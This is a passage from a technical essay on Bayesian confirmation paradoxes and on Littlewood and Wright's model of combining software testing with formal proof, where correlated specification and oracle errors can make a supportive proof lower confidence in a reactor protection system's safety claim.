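If we already know the winner is local, the probability that the winner is a junior is 1/3 if a man won and 1 if a woman won, since both local women are juniors. The likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that a man won is therefore 1/3, although it would have been 3/2 if we hadn't known the winner was local. Together, the two facts leave the hypothesis less probable than it was at the start, whereas in the testing and proof example, confidence after both successes stayed above its starting value.

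Salmon also shows that evidence can confirm a hypothesis while disconfirming something that follows from it, just as the proof raised confidence in perfection but lowered confidence in the weaker claim about the pfd. In one of his invented cases, a patient almost certainly has pneumonia, but the doctor does not know whether it is viral or bacterial. The doctor then gets a positive result from a test that is good at detecting the rare patients who have both. The probabilities of bacterial and viral pneumonia each rise from 50% to 90%. But the probability that the patient has pneumonia at all falls from 98% to 91%, because patients who test positive without having both kinds usually have neither.

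Salmon traced these anomalies to evidence that changes how relevant one statement is to another. He knew of no real case from the history of science, but did not think this settled the matter. If such reversals do not happen in practice, scientists must know more about their evidence than that each piece confirms the hypothesis. He concluded that knowing only this is too little to be useful, and that anyone combining evidence needs at least rough numbers.

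### Different tests from the same unreliable source

A shared source of error can produce the same effect. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models a scientist who tests two consequences of a hypothesis with the same instrument, which may not work. Each consequence holds with probability *p* if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability *q* if it is false. With probability *r*, the instrument is reliable and its reports are always correct. Otherwise, it gives a positive report with probability *a*, whatever the facts.

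A first positive report always raises confidence in the hypothesis. A second one, about the other consequence, raises it further only if

*pqr* + (1 − *r*)*a*(*p* + *q* − *a*) > 0

A second positive report most easily lowers confidence when the instrument is probably unreliable, when an unreliable instrument would often report positively, and when the consequences are improbable even if the hypothesis is true. Take *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9, and suppose that the hypothesis starts at 50%. The first positive report raises it to 56.5% and the second lowers it to 54.2%. The probability that the instrument is reliable falls from 50% to 22% and then to 9.5%, because two positive reports are much more likely from an unreliable instrument than from a reliable one.

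Bovens and Hartmann prove that confidence always rises if the second report comes from a second, independent instrument. With the same figures, confidence reaches 62.8%. Each report depends on its own consequence and its own instrument, so the reports are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

Repeating the original test on the original instrument is also safe. It would raise confidence slightly, to 57.1%, leaving it higher than a different test on that instrument would. This conflicts with the variety-of-evidence thesis, the common view that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repetition does, other things being equal.

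Several philosophers objected to treating a broken instrument as one that answers at random. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, Claveau (2013) supposed instead that unreliable sources are systematically biased, and found that the thesis then holds when sources are either fully independent or fully dependent. Between those extremes, more independence did not always give stronger confirmation. Claveau and Grenier later wrote that the thesis fails in that model only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes let reliable instruments make random errors and let biased ones be only partly biased. The thesis still failed, but over a considerably smaller range of cases.

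This debate is mostly about whether varied evidence is better than uniform evidence. A second leg might be worse than some alternative and still raise confidence, so the thesis can fail without confidence falling. In the numerical example, confidence would still fall if an unreliable instrument always reported positively instead of answering at random. The first report would raise confidence to 56.0% and the second would lower it to 53.5%.

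### Unanimous witnesses and hidden failures

The clearest statistical version involves many pieces of evidence of the same kind. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick the culprit from a line of people. Its error rates come from an experiment with simulated crimes. Witnesses identify a guilty suspect 52% of the time. When the suspect is innocent, 80% of witnesses still pick somebody, and the paper assumes they choose at random among six people, so they identify the suspect 13.3% of the time. Taken alone, each identification therefore supports guilt, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.

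They then added a small chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out from the others. In a biased parade, each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of parades are biased and the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses all choose the suspect. A fourth who agrees lowers it to 92%.

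The general condition explains the drop. If three witnesses have all picked an innocent suspect, the parade was probably biased (about a 76% chance), so a fourth witness has a 71% chance of picking the same person. If the suspect is guilty, the three identifications need no special explanation, and the fourth witness has only a 54% chance of agreeing.

When bias is rarer, the peak comes later but still occurs. With one biased parade in 10,000, the probability of guilt is highest after five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, voted to convict in a capital case. They caution that the model assumes independent votes, whereas real judges confer.

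Their model also shows when a fall in confidence is temporary. In another example, archaeologists test where a Roman pot was made, but a few pots contain a contaminant that makes the test come out positive 90% of the time regardless of origin. If 1% of pots are contaminated, confidence in a British origin peaks at five positive results and then drifts back towards 50%. If the test could still distinguish slightly between the two origins in contaminated pots, confidence would still fall at first, but it would rise again once enough positive results had accumulated.

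*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) derives a similar reversal from a different model, in which the numbers of strong and weak successful experiments both depend on how much interest a hypothesis attracts.

A hidden failure can limit how far confidence rises without ever making it fall. Gunn and colleagues also examined the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic software runs repeatedly to check that a number is prime. A composite (non-prime) number passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so many rounds should make the chance of accepting one negligible. But a memory error could flip a bit in the program and make it accept every number. For a computer that has run for a month, they put the probability of such an error at about 2.6 in 10 trillion. Passing further rounds cannot reduce the risk below that level, but it cannot lower confidence either, because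 a prime number always passes.

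## A computed model of testing combined with proof

In Littlewood and Wright's model of testing combined with proof, a successful second leg often raises confidence, and in one example it removes almost two-thirds of the remaining doubt. But under one set of prior beliefs, an assessor's confidence falls from 99.96% after a long test without failures to 96.71% after learning that a proof has also succeeded. This happens mainly because the assessor believes perfect systems are rare, and so takes a successful proof as a sign that the specification may be wrong.

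### The network

The model is a Bayesian network with six variables:

- the system's true pfd, which nobody can observe directly
- the specification, which is correct or wrong
- the oracle, which is correct or wrong
- the test result, which is "no failures" or "failures"
- the verification result, which is "verified" or "not verified"
- the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, which the assessor accepts or rejects

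The specification influences the pfd and the oracle. The test result depends on the pfd and the oracle, and the verification result depends on the pfd and the specification. Acceptance depends only on the two results. When both legs succeed, which is the ideal observation case, the assessor always accepts the claim.

The oracle and the pfd are connected only through the specification, so evidence that the oracle is faulty lowers confidence in the system only because it makes a wrong specification more likely.

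An analyst can easily remove one leg from this network to see what the other achieves alone. Combining two single-leg models into a two-leg model is harder. Littlewood and Wright point out that there is no standard procedure for this, because someone has to decide how the legs are connected, and neither single-leg model contains that information.

### The assumptions about each leg

If the specification is correct, a perfect system fails verification with probability α, and an imperfect system passes with probability ξ. For simplicity, ξ does not depend on how unreliable the imperfect system is. If the specification is wrong, every system passes.

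The testing leg has a similar structure. If the oracle is correct, a system whose pfd is *s* passes *n* tests without a recorded failure with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ, but if the oracle is wrong, every system passes. In the model, the simulated demands match real use exactly, which Littlewood and Wright admit is unrealistic.

They describe the two "every system passes" assumptions as conservative, because under them a success reassures the assessor as little as possible. But they think setting ξ to zero may be too optimistic.

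The assessor must also have beliefs about the pfd before seeing any evidence. The model gives a pfd of exactly zero its own probability and spreads the rest over the values above zero using a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Bloomfield and colleagues treat zero separately because the reasons for believing that a system has no faults differ from the reasons for believing that its faults have a vanishingly small effect. The assessor needs one set of these beliefs for a correct specification and another for a wrong one. For any threshold the assessor picks, the pfd must be more likely to exceed it if the specification is wrong.

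### The doubt formula

Twelve numbers describe an assessor's beliefs and the amount of testing. Three fix the joint probabilities for the specification and the oracle:

| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | π₁ | π₂ |
| Specification wrong | π₃ | π₄ |

The four entries add up to 1, so only three need to be chosen. Two more numbers are the probabilities that a system is perfect, *g* if the specification is correct and *h* if it is wrong. Another four set the shapes of the two beta distributions, and the last three are α, ξ and *n*.

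For an imperfect system built to a correct specification, write *D* for the probability that it is worse than the target, *M* for the probability that it would pass all *n* tests with a correct oracle, and *E* for the probability of both. Write *D*′, *M*′ and *E*′ for the same probabilities under a wrong specification. Littlewood and Wright's formula, in slightly simpler notation, is then

doubt = *U* / *P*

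where

*U* = ξ(1 − *g*)(π₁*E* + π₂*D*) + (1 − *h*)(π₃*E*′ + π₄*D*′)

*P* = (1 − α)*g*(π₁ + π₂) + *h*(π₃ + π₄) + ξ(1 − *g*)(π₁*M* + π₂) + (1 − *h*)(π₃*M*′ + π₄)

*U* is the probability that a system is worse than the target but passes both legs. *P* is the probability that any system passes both. Doubt is therefore the share of passing systems that are worse than the target.

The term π₄*D*′ is the model's shared failure case. It represents unsafe systems for which the specification and the oracle are both wrong. It does not contain *n* or ξ, so neither more testing nor a more reliable proof technique can reduce it.

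The same formula covers each leg alone. Setting *n* to 0 removes the tests. Setting α to 0 and ξ to 1 removes the proof, because every system then passes verification and a pass carries no information.

### An example in which the second leg helps

Littlewood and Wright give an example in which the assessor is 65% sure that the specification is correct and 50% sure that the oracle is correct. A system has a 50% chance of being perfect if its specification is correct and a 40% chance if it is wrong. An imperfect system has an average pfd of 1 in 1,000. The proof technique is good, with α at 1% and ξ at 4%. The system passes 4,602 tests.

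Doubt about the safety claim is about 20% before any evidence, 12% after either the proof or the tests alone, and 4.5% after both. Multiplying the two single-leg doubts would give 1.4%, which is far too optimistic. The second leg still removes nearly two-thirds of the doubt left by the first.

The legs work well together because they have different weaknesses. About three-quarters of the unsafe systems that pass the tests have a wrong oracle but a correct specification, and the proof stops 96% of those.

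However, the example is less typical than it looks. Littlewood and Wright say that the covariance between a correct specification and a correct oracle is 0.075, which would mean that the two tend to be right or wrong together. But the probabilities they print give a covariance of −0.075. The oracle is correct in 71% of the cases where the specification is wrong, and in only 38% of the cases where the specification is correct. The published doubts of 12%, 12% and 4.5% match the printed probabilities.

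With a covariance of +0.075 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a doubt of 12% with the proof alone, 13% with the tests alone and 9.1% with both. The second leg still helps, but it removes only about a quarter of the doubt left by the proof. This smaller gain is probably more realistic, since Littlewood and Wright expect errors in the specification and the oracle to occur together.

### How correlated errors use up the gain

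In a simpler example, the proof technique never makes mistakes and the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, doubt after the testing and proof both succeed is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, even though the assessor is equally unsure of the specification.

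Littlewood and Wright also varied the correlation while keeping the chance of each error fixed. In one set of calculations, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, α and ξ are both 10%, and there are 4,602 tests. Littlewood and Wright give the figures in the second row below, and the other figures follow from their formula.

| How often the oracle is wrong when the specification is wrong | Doubt after proof | Doubt after tests | Doubt after both |
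|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 12% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 70% | 12% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 12% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

If the errors are independent, adding the proof to the tests halves the doubt. At 50%, the proof removes only about a sixth of the doubt. At 70% it has no effect on confidence, and beyond that it makes the assessor slightly less confident than the tests alone.

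In the bottom row, adding a supportive proof to the tests lowers confidence. The assessor starts at 79% and would reach 88% with the proof alone or 91% with the tests alone, but ends at just under 90% with both. Littlewood and Wright suggest that correlations this high may be implausible, but the assessor's other beliefs are not strange. The assessor believes that half the systems with a correct specification are perfect, and has ordinary doubts about both the specification and the oracle.

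The gain also shrinks when the assessor trusts the specification and the oracle less. If each has a 60% chance of being wrong and the covariance stays at the value used in the 50% row, doubt is 23% after the proof, 20% after the tests and 19% after both.

### Single legs that lower confidence

A success can also lower confidence when there is only one leg. Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for such cases, which is why the parameters in their more surprising examples have many decimal places.

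In the testing example, an assessor begins 99.583% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. The assessor's confidence falls to 66.803% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure.

The drop results from the assessor's beliefs about good systems. If the specification is correct, the assessor is almost certain that the pfd is close to 4 in 10,000, which is well within the target but high enough to expect about seven failures in 17,921 tests. If the oracle is also correct, the probability of seeing no failures is only about 0.7%, whereas a wrong oracle guarantees that none are seen. Seeing no failures therefore raises the probability of a wrong oracle from 0.6% to 47%. Because the two errors usually occur together, it also raises the probability of a wrong specification, from 0.4% to 33%, and under these beliefs nearly all systems built to a wrong specification are unsafe.

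Littlewood and Wright also found a milder version of this effect elsewhere in the model. As the number of failure-free tests increased, doubt about the claim fell to a minimum and then rose very slightly.

Later work found a similar decline when an assessor doubts that successive test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate the lowest confidence compatible with what such an assessor can justify. Unless the assessor has enough confidence before testing starts, a growing run of good results eventually lowers this confidence. In some scenarios, a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also reports that failure-free testing can eventually undermine confidence, while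 an assessor who assumes independence moves steadily towards certainty.

A successful proof can lower confidence in the same way. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor's confidence falls from 99.972% to 77.064% when the proof succeeds. If the specification is correct, only about one system in 700 is perfect and the proof succeeds for about one system in 1,000, but if the specification is wrong, the proof always succeeds. Success therefore multiplies the odds that the specification is wrong by about 1,000, raising the probability from 0.028% to 23%.

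Neither of these legs is supportive, so it would not be very surprising if they also lowered confidence as second legs. It is harder to say whether a proof that raises confidence on its own can lower it after successful tests.

### The central case

Littlewood and Wright's main example uses 10,006 tests. The assessor's confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 is:

| | No proof | Successful proof |
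|---|---|---|
| No tests | 80.01% | 96.59% |
| Successful tests | 99.9627% | 96.71% |

Each leg strongly supports the claim on its own, and after seeing both, the assessor is still much more confident than at the start. But adding the proof to the tests raises the assessor's doubt from 0.0373% to 3.29%, which is about 88 times as high.

From the published figures, the odds in favour of the claim are about 2,680 to 1 after the tests and about 29 to 1 after both the tests and the proof. Given that the tests have succeeded, the proof therefore counts against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 29 / 2,680, or about 0.011. Taken alone, the proof has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of the claim.

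The 0.011 can be explained with a million hypothetical systems in the proportions the assessor believes in. The counts below follow from the published parameters and are rounded.

| Kind of system | At the start | Pass tests | Pass proof | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification, perfect | 9,694 | 9,694 | 8,490 | 8,490 |
| Correct specification, imperfect but within target | 790,400 | 771,900 | 4 | 4 |
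| Correct specification, worse than target | 199,600 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong specification, within target | 40 | 39 | 40 | 39 |
| Wrong specification, worse than target | 301 | 290 | 301 | 290 |

At the start, almost all the unsafe systems are ordinary bad systems built to a correct specification. Testing or proof alone filters out practically all of them. This is why the proof by itself raises confidence in the safety claim, even though it also filters out nearly every safe system.

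The tests have already removed the ordinary bad systems. About 782,000 systems remain, of which 291 are unsafe, nearly all because both the specification and the oracle are wrong. The proof removes one of the unsafe systems, but also about 773,000 safe ones, because only about 1% of systems with a correct specification are perfect and imperfect systems almost never pass the proof. That leaves about 8,800 systems, of which 290 are unsafe.

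A safe system that has passed the tests therefore has about a 1.1% chance of passing the proof, while an unsafe one has a more than 99% chance. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.011. This is the same pattern as in the four-state example, but here the probabilities come from a full model.

The single proof that lowered confidence did so in nearly the same way. That assessor was 99.97% confident before seeing any evidence and gave a 0.028% probability that the specification was wrong. In the central case, the tests bring the assessor to a similar position, with 99.96% confidence and a 0.042% probability that the specification is wrong. A proof that raised confidence when the assessor started at 80% lowers it when added after the tests.

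### Littlewood and Wright's explanation

Littlewood and Wright explain the fall somewhat differently. In their account, the clean test record first makes the assessor doubt the oracle more. Because the assessor thinks that errors in the oracle and the specification tend to occur together, doubt about the specification also increases. The proof depends on the specification, so it then adds less support and can even lower confidence. Littlewood called this a "backstairs" chain of reasoning in a keynote talk the same year, *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (2007).

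Their own table shows that this effect exists but is small:

| Evidence so far | Probability of a wrong oracle | Probability of a wrong specification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033% | 0.034% |
| Tests | 0.043% | 0.042% |
| Proof | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Both | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The tests multiply doubt about the specification by about 1.2, and the proof then multiplies it by about 89. Doubt rises after the tests because they remove about 218,000 systems with correct specifications and only about 11 with wrong ones, so systems with wrong specifications make up a slightly larger share of those left.

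If the tests had left doubt about the specification at its original 0.034%, the proof would still have raised it to about 3.0%, and confidence in the claim would have ended at about 97.3% instead of 96.7%. So the tests' effect on trust in the specification accounts for very little of the fall. Confidence falls mainly because the tests have already removed the ordinary bad systems, the only ones the proof could usefully remove, and the proof then removes almost all the good ones.

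The drop in confidence still requires correlation between the two errors. If they were independent, with each as probable as before, the formula would give 99.991% after the tests and 99.999% after both the tests and the proof, so the proof would help. Tests with a correct oracle would have caught nearly all the unsafe systems with wrong specifications, and the proof would mostly be checking unsafe systems that a wrong oracle had passed.

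As in the four-state example, how far confidence falls depends mainly on how rare perfect systems are. If half of the systems with a correct specification were perfect and the other beliefs stayed the same, confidence would still fall after the proof, but only from 99.967% to 99.934%.

### Adding tests to a proof

Littlewood and Wright also looked for the reverse case, in which supportive tests lower confidence after a supportive proof, and found none. They conjecture that this cannot happen in their model as long as a wrong specification makes high pfds more probable, but they do not prove the conjecture for the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000.

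Part of the conjecture is easy to confirm. If ξ is zero, no imperfect system can pass verification against a correct specification, so a system that passes verification is either perfect or has a wrong specification. A perfect system is certain to pass the tests. Among systems with a wrong specification, the oracle is equally likely to be wrong whatever the pfd, so a safer system is at least as likely to pass as a less safe one. No unsafe system is therefore more likely to pass than any safe one, and success in the tests cannot lower confidence. In the central case ξ is about 5 in a million, so these conditions very nearly hold.

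As the four-state example showed, the proof lacks this protection when it comes second.

Tests that follow a proof may still add almost no confidence. In another example found by search, the assessor starts with 59.125% confidence in the claim. The proof alone raises this to 67.018%, 19,921 successful tests alone raise it to 70.759%, and both together raise it to 67.025%. After the proof, the tests therefore add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Nearly every system that passes the proof is either perfect or has both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, and systems of both kinds pass the tests anyway.

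Littlewood and Wright use this example to make a point about tests, but it is also another case where a second leg lowers confidence. An assessor who sees the tests first and then the proof drops from 70.8% confidence to 67.0%. The assessor gives the specification a 57% chance of being correct and believes that 19% of systems with a correct specification are perfect. These beliefs are less extreme than in the central case, but the errors in the specification and the oracle are almost perfectly correlated. When the specification is wrong, the oracle is also wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

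Littlewood and Wright proved, as mentioned earlier, that passing tests cannot lower confidence in a claim of perfection, because a perfect system is certain to pass them. The same argument does not work for adding a proof to tests when α is above zero, because a perfect system might then fail verification.

### How much depends on the model's assumptions

Littlewood and Wright doubt that any expert would hold all the beliefs in their central case, and they mention two that seem unlikely. One is a 99.966% probability that the specification is correct. The other is the shape of the beta distributions, which rise steeply as the pfd approaches 1. This shape means the assessor expects about one system in eight to fail on more than 99% of demands, which would be a strange belief about a reactor protection system that had reached final assessment.

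They also ask whether their conservative assumptions cause the surprising results. For the single proof that lowers confidence, they think these assumptions probably exaggerate the effect, but that it could survive some relaxation of them. In the central case, the same formula can be used to check the assumption that a wrong specification guarantees a successful proof. The proof would still lower confidence after the tests unless it succeeded for fewer than about 1.1% of systems with wrong specifications, so the result would hold even if the assumption were far from true.

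The size of the fall in confidence depends much more on the assumption about the oracle. A wrong oracle in this model misses every failure, even when the system fails on nearly every one of 10,006 demands. If a wrong oracle detected one failure in a thousand, confidence would be about 99.998% after the tests and 99.83% after both the tests and the proof. Adding the proof would still make doubt about 90 times as large, but confidence would fall by less than a fifth of a percentage point, which would be unlikely to change a regulator's decision.

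Other simplifications are harder to assess. The model includes only tests and proof, and leaves out other evidence such as the competence of the people who built the system. It treats a specification as either correct or wrong, though a real one might contain a single minor error. Littlewood and Wright accepted these limits because they wanted a formula they could examine term by term. They had not expected the effect when they built the model, and they think they could easily have missed it, or been unable to explain it, with a typical Bayesian network analysis, which produces only a final number.

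Littlewood and Wright's paper shows only that such falls in confidence might happen. In his keynote, Littlewood said he was not sure whether they could occur in practice, but that it would be difficult to justify ruling them out. He and Wright did not think the simplifications had produced the falls, though they were not certain. He added that they had also seen plausible beliefs for which the second leg gave a respectable increase in confidence.

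## Whether realistic beliefs would produce the fall

A successful proof can lower confidence even under fairly ordinary beliefs, though the fall is then often small. Littlewood and Wright suggested that limits on what any competent expert could believe might eventually rule out the surprising results.

### Relaxing the central case

Three features of the central case look unrealistic: the near-certainty that the specification is correct, the distributions concentrated near pfds of 0 and 1, and the assumption that a proof always succeeds against a wrong specification. Each row below changes one of these and keeps the other beliefs the same. The figures follow from Littlewood and Wright's formula.

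| Change to the central case | Confidence after tests | After tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.963% | 96.7% |
| Specification wrong with probability 0.2%, not 0.034% | 99.78% | 83.6% |
| Pfds of imperfect systems average 1 in 1,000, with no pile-up near 1 and much less near 0 | 99.88% | 98.6% |
| Proof succeeds against half of wrong specifications | 99.963% | 98.3% |
| Proof succeeds against a tenth of them | 99.963% | 99.66% |
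| Proof succeeds against a hundredth of them | 99.963% | 99.966% |

Confidence falls further when the assessor is less sure that the specification is correct. The assessor must also be nearly certain of the specification for the proof to support the claim at all. If the assessor thought the specification had more than about a 0.25% chance of being wrong, the proof alone would lower confidence from its starting value of about 80%.

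The shape of the distributions has a large effect. In the central case, the assessor believes that half of the imperfect systems built to a correct specification have a pfd below 10⁻²⁷. Such a system would never fail in practice, so no feasible test could distinguish it from a perfect one, but it would almost certainly fail the proof. Bloomfield and colleagues expected the opposite shape, in which the probability density usually drops towards zero as the pfd does, apart from any probability given to the system being perfect.

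The third row has a smoother distribution, which Littlewood and Wright use in several of their other examples. Tests now eliminate most of the imperfect systems that meet the target, so perfect systems make up about 10% of those left, compared with about 1% in the central case. The proof still makes doubt 11 times as large, but confidence falls by 1.2 percentage points instead of 3.3.

The last three rows relax the assumption about wrong specifications. The fall shrinks steadily and disappears at the 1.1% threshold. The true rate is hard to estimate. A wrong specification that contradicts itself might make the proof fail, but a misunderstanding shared by the programmers probably would not.

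### A less extreme assessor

Changing one belief at a time leaves the others as strange as before. Suppose instead that an assessor holds the following, more ordinary beliefs:

- The specification has a 1% chance of being wrong.
- The oracle is wrong half the time if the specification is wrong, and 0.5% of the time if it is correct.
- Imperfect systems have an average pfd of 1 in 1,000, with the same smooth distribution as before.
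- Against a correct specification, the proof fails for 10% of perfect systems and succeeds for 1% of imperfect ones.
- A wrong specification halves the chance that a system is perfect.

The system passes 4,602 tests. The formula gives these results for three different beliefs about perfection:

| Share of perfect systems if the specification is correct | No evidence | Proof only | Tests only | Tests and proof |
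|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.6% | 74.7% | 97.8% | 88.8% |
| 10% | 66.9% | 93.7% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 30% | 74.2% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

Both legs are supportive in every row. If the assessor expects 1% of systems to be perfect, adding the proof to the tests lowers confidence by nine percentage points. At 10%, it lowers confidence by about a third of a point, and at 30% it raises confidence.

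The small fall in the 10% row also disappears if the proof succeeds against fewer than about 80% of wrong specifications. In Littlewood and Wright's mild case, with a 20% chance of a wrong specification and perfectly correlated errors, the threshold is about 78%. In the 1% row, the fall disappears only below about 12%.

Which row is realistic depends on the system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) contrasts two ways an expert might reason. One expert thinks a system is so simple, and its designers so careful, that they may have got it completely right, while another thinks a system is too complex to be free of faults but that its pfd is probably tiny. Bishop and colleagues expect real experts to be more comfortable with the first way. A large fall in confidence requires reasoning closer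 to the second.

There is a little evidence about what experts believe. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 people with experience of safety-rated systems a 20-minute presentation on a safety-critical system, answered their questions and let them discuss their judgments. Three judged the system's failure rate to be very high. The other nine were about 90% confident that its pfd was below 1 in 100, but the average pfd implied by their beliefs was still about 1 in 100, because even a small chance of a very high pfd raises the average a lot.

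These experts were much less confident than the assessor in the central case, even though the claim they were judging was weaker. However, three of the 12 were doubters, which makes a second peak at high pfds seem less strange. Whether a proof would have lowered these experts' confidence also depends on what they believed about perfection and about errors shared by the specification and the oracle.

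### Asking what a failed proof would mean

After successful tests, an assessor can rule out a fall by asking whether a failed proof would lower their confidence. If it would, then by the averaging rule a successful proof must raise it.

In the central case, a failed proof would raise confidence from 99.963% to about 99.9999%. Few engineers would expect a failed proof to reassure them, which is some evidence that few engineers hold these beliefs.

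But the check is weakest when the fall in confidence is largest. After the tests, the assessor in the central case thinks the proof has about a 99% chance of failing, so a rise of less than 0.04 percentage points after a failure balances a fall of more than 3 points after a success. Nobody can detect such a small rise by introspection. Some engineers would say that a failed proof makes no difference to them, because real programs never match their specifications exactly, but they may be the ones whose confidence should fall when a proof succeeds.

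People may also be picturing a more informative failure than the one in the model, where the result is just "not verified". A real failed proof often shows which step went wrong, and engineers can then judge whether the underlying fault is dangerous. An assessor who imagines finding a dangerous fault will expect to lose confidence, but we can't infer from this how the assessor would react to learning only that the proof had failed.

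### What a single belief can guarantee

Littlewood and Wright's formula needs twelve numbers. Bishop and colleagues say it is hard to get even one or two points on an expert's distribution. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, takes a single belief from the expert and finds the worst distribution consistent with it.

The idea has an informal precedent in the licensing of Sizewell B. The original requirement for its protection software was a pfd no worse than 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators eventually accepted the system on the basis of a pfd of 1 in 1,000. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the stricter figure made it safe to treat the looser one as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know when such reasoning is justified.

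Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005 and will say nothing more. Before any tests, the worst distribution puts 99% of the probability at 0.0005 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

or about 1 in 95. The 1% doubt accounts for nearly all of it. For the same reason, an expert who wanted to guarantee a figure of 1 in 1,000 without any tests would need 99.91% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 10,000.

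A system that always fails could not pass even one test, so after 50 demands without failure, the worst distribution puts the doubtful 1% at a pfd of about 0.02. A system with that pfd fails often enough to matter but still has a 36% chance of surviving 50 demands. Bayes' rule reduces its probability from 1% to about 0.4%, and the chance of failure on the next demand drops to 0.000573.

Further successes can never raise this bound, which is the highest expected pfd among all the permitted distributions. Whatever distribution the expert holds, a success shifts probability towards lower pfds, so the expected pfd cannot rise. As testing continues, the bound approaches 0.0005 but never goes below it.

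Bishop and colleagues warn that the worst distribution for one measure is not generally the worst for another. For confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005, the worst distribution puts the doubtful 1% just above that value, where testing can hardly distinguish it from the rest. Guaranteed confidence then stays at 99% however many tests succeed. Guaranteed confidence in the weaker claim, that the pfd is below 0.001, rises from 99% to 99.9% after 4,602 successful tests.

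None of these guarantees can fall, but the method assumes a perfect oracle, representative tests and only one kind of evidence. It therefore leaves out the shared errors that make a second leg dangerous. Bishop and colleagues list other kinds of evidence as future work.

The same worst-case approach can be applied to two legs. Write *u* for the highest probability the assessor would give to a system being unsafe and passing, and *v* for the lowest probability of its being safe and passing. Then

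doubt ≤ *u* / (*u* + *v*)

For example, suppose *u* is 0.1% with or without the proof, because most unsafe systems that pass have both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle. If *v* is 60% for the tests alone and 1% for the tests and proof together, guaranteed confidence falls from 99.8% to 90.9%. The assessor can then promise less to a regulator, although the assessor's actual confidence may not have fallen. This calculation needs only an upper and a lower limit for each stage, so it is much less demanding than a full model.

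### Belief in possible perfection

An expert may also give some probability to a system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues show that the bound on the chance of failure can then go below 0.0005. With enough failure-free demands, confidence in perfection approaches certainty, however low it started.

Failure-free testing can take a very long time to raise confidence that a system is perfect. Suppose the expert starts with 10% confidence in perfection and believes that imperfect systems have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.0005. After 10,000 demands without failure, confidence in perfection is about 94%. If imperfect systems instead had a pfd of one in a billion, the same tests would leave confidence in perfection at about 10%.

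The assessor in the central case is close to the second position, because the tests raise confidence in perfection only from 0.97% to 1.2%. If the tests had already persuaded the assessor that the system was perfect, the assessor would expect the proof to succeed and would have little reason to suspect the specification.

### Tests that may be correlated

As Salako and Zhao's results showed, guaranteed confidence can fall once the assessor doubts that the tests are independent.

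In an invented example, an assessor gives a 90% probability to a pfd of 0.0005 and 10% to a pfd of 0.002, and the claim is that the pfd is below 0.001. There is also a 1% chance, whatever the pfd, that the tests are so similar that they all give the same result. If every test succeeds, confidence in the claim rises to 99.4% after 3,000 tests, then drops to 93.8% after 10,000 and eventually falls almost to 90%.

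If the tests had been independent, even the better system would probably have failed at least once by the 10,000th. After 10,000 successes, it is more likely that the tests have been repeating one another, in which case all of them together provide only as much evidence as one. Confidence would not fall in this way if the better system were perfect.

### Whether the numbers can be trusted

All these calculations need someone to supply numbers, and some safety researchers doubt that such numbers mean much. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques. Where they could reproduce a published example, they altered it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve.

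One technique scored an argument covering 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good verification evidence for one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, and the score fell to 0.079. With a different technique, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

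Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would not accept these arguments, because a claim held with 0.1% confidence would fail its logical check. If the calculation were done anyway, their formula would multiply the 90% confidence in the rest of the argument by 0.1%, giving less than 0.1%.

This answer works well for an argument with an obviously weak part. It helps less when both legs have succeeded and every individual claim looks strong, because the danger then comes from how errors in the specification and the oracle are related, which the logical check does not measure. For such dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a theory developed for the particular combination of evidence to a Bayesian network. The theory might show, for instance, that a certain kind of testing finds some classes of fault and static analysis finds others.

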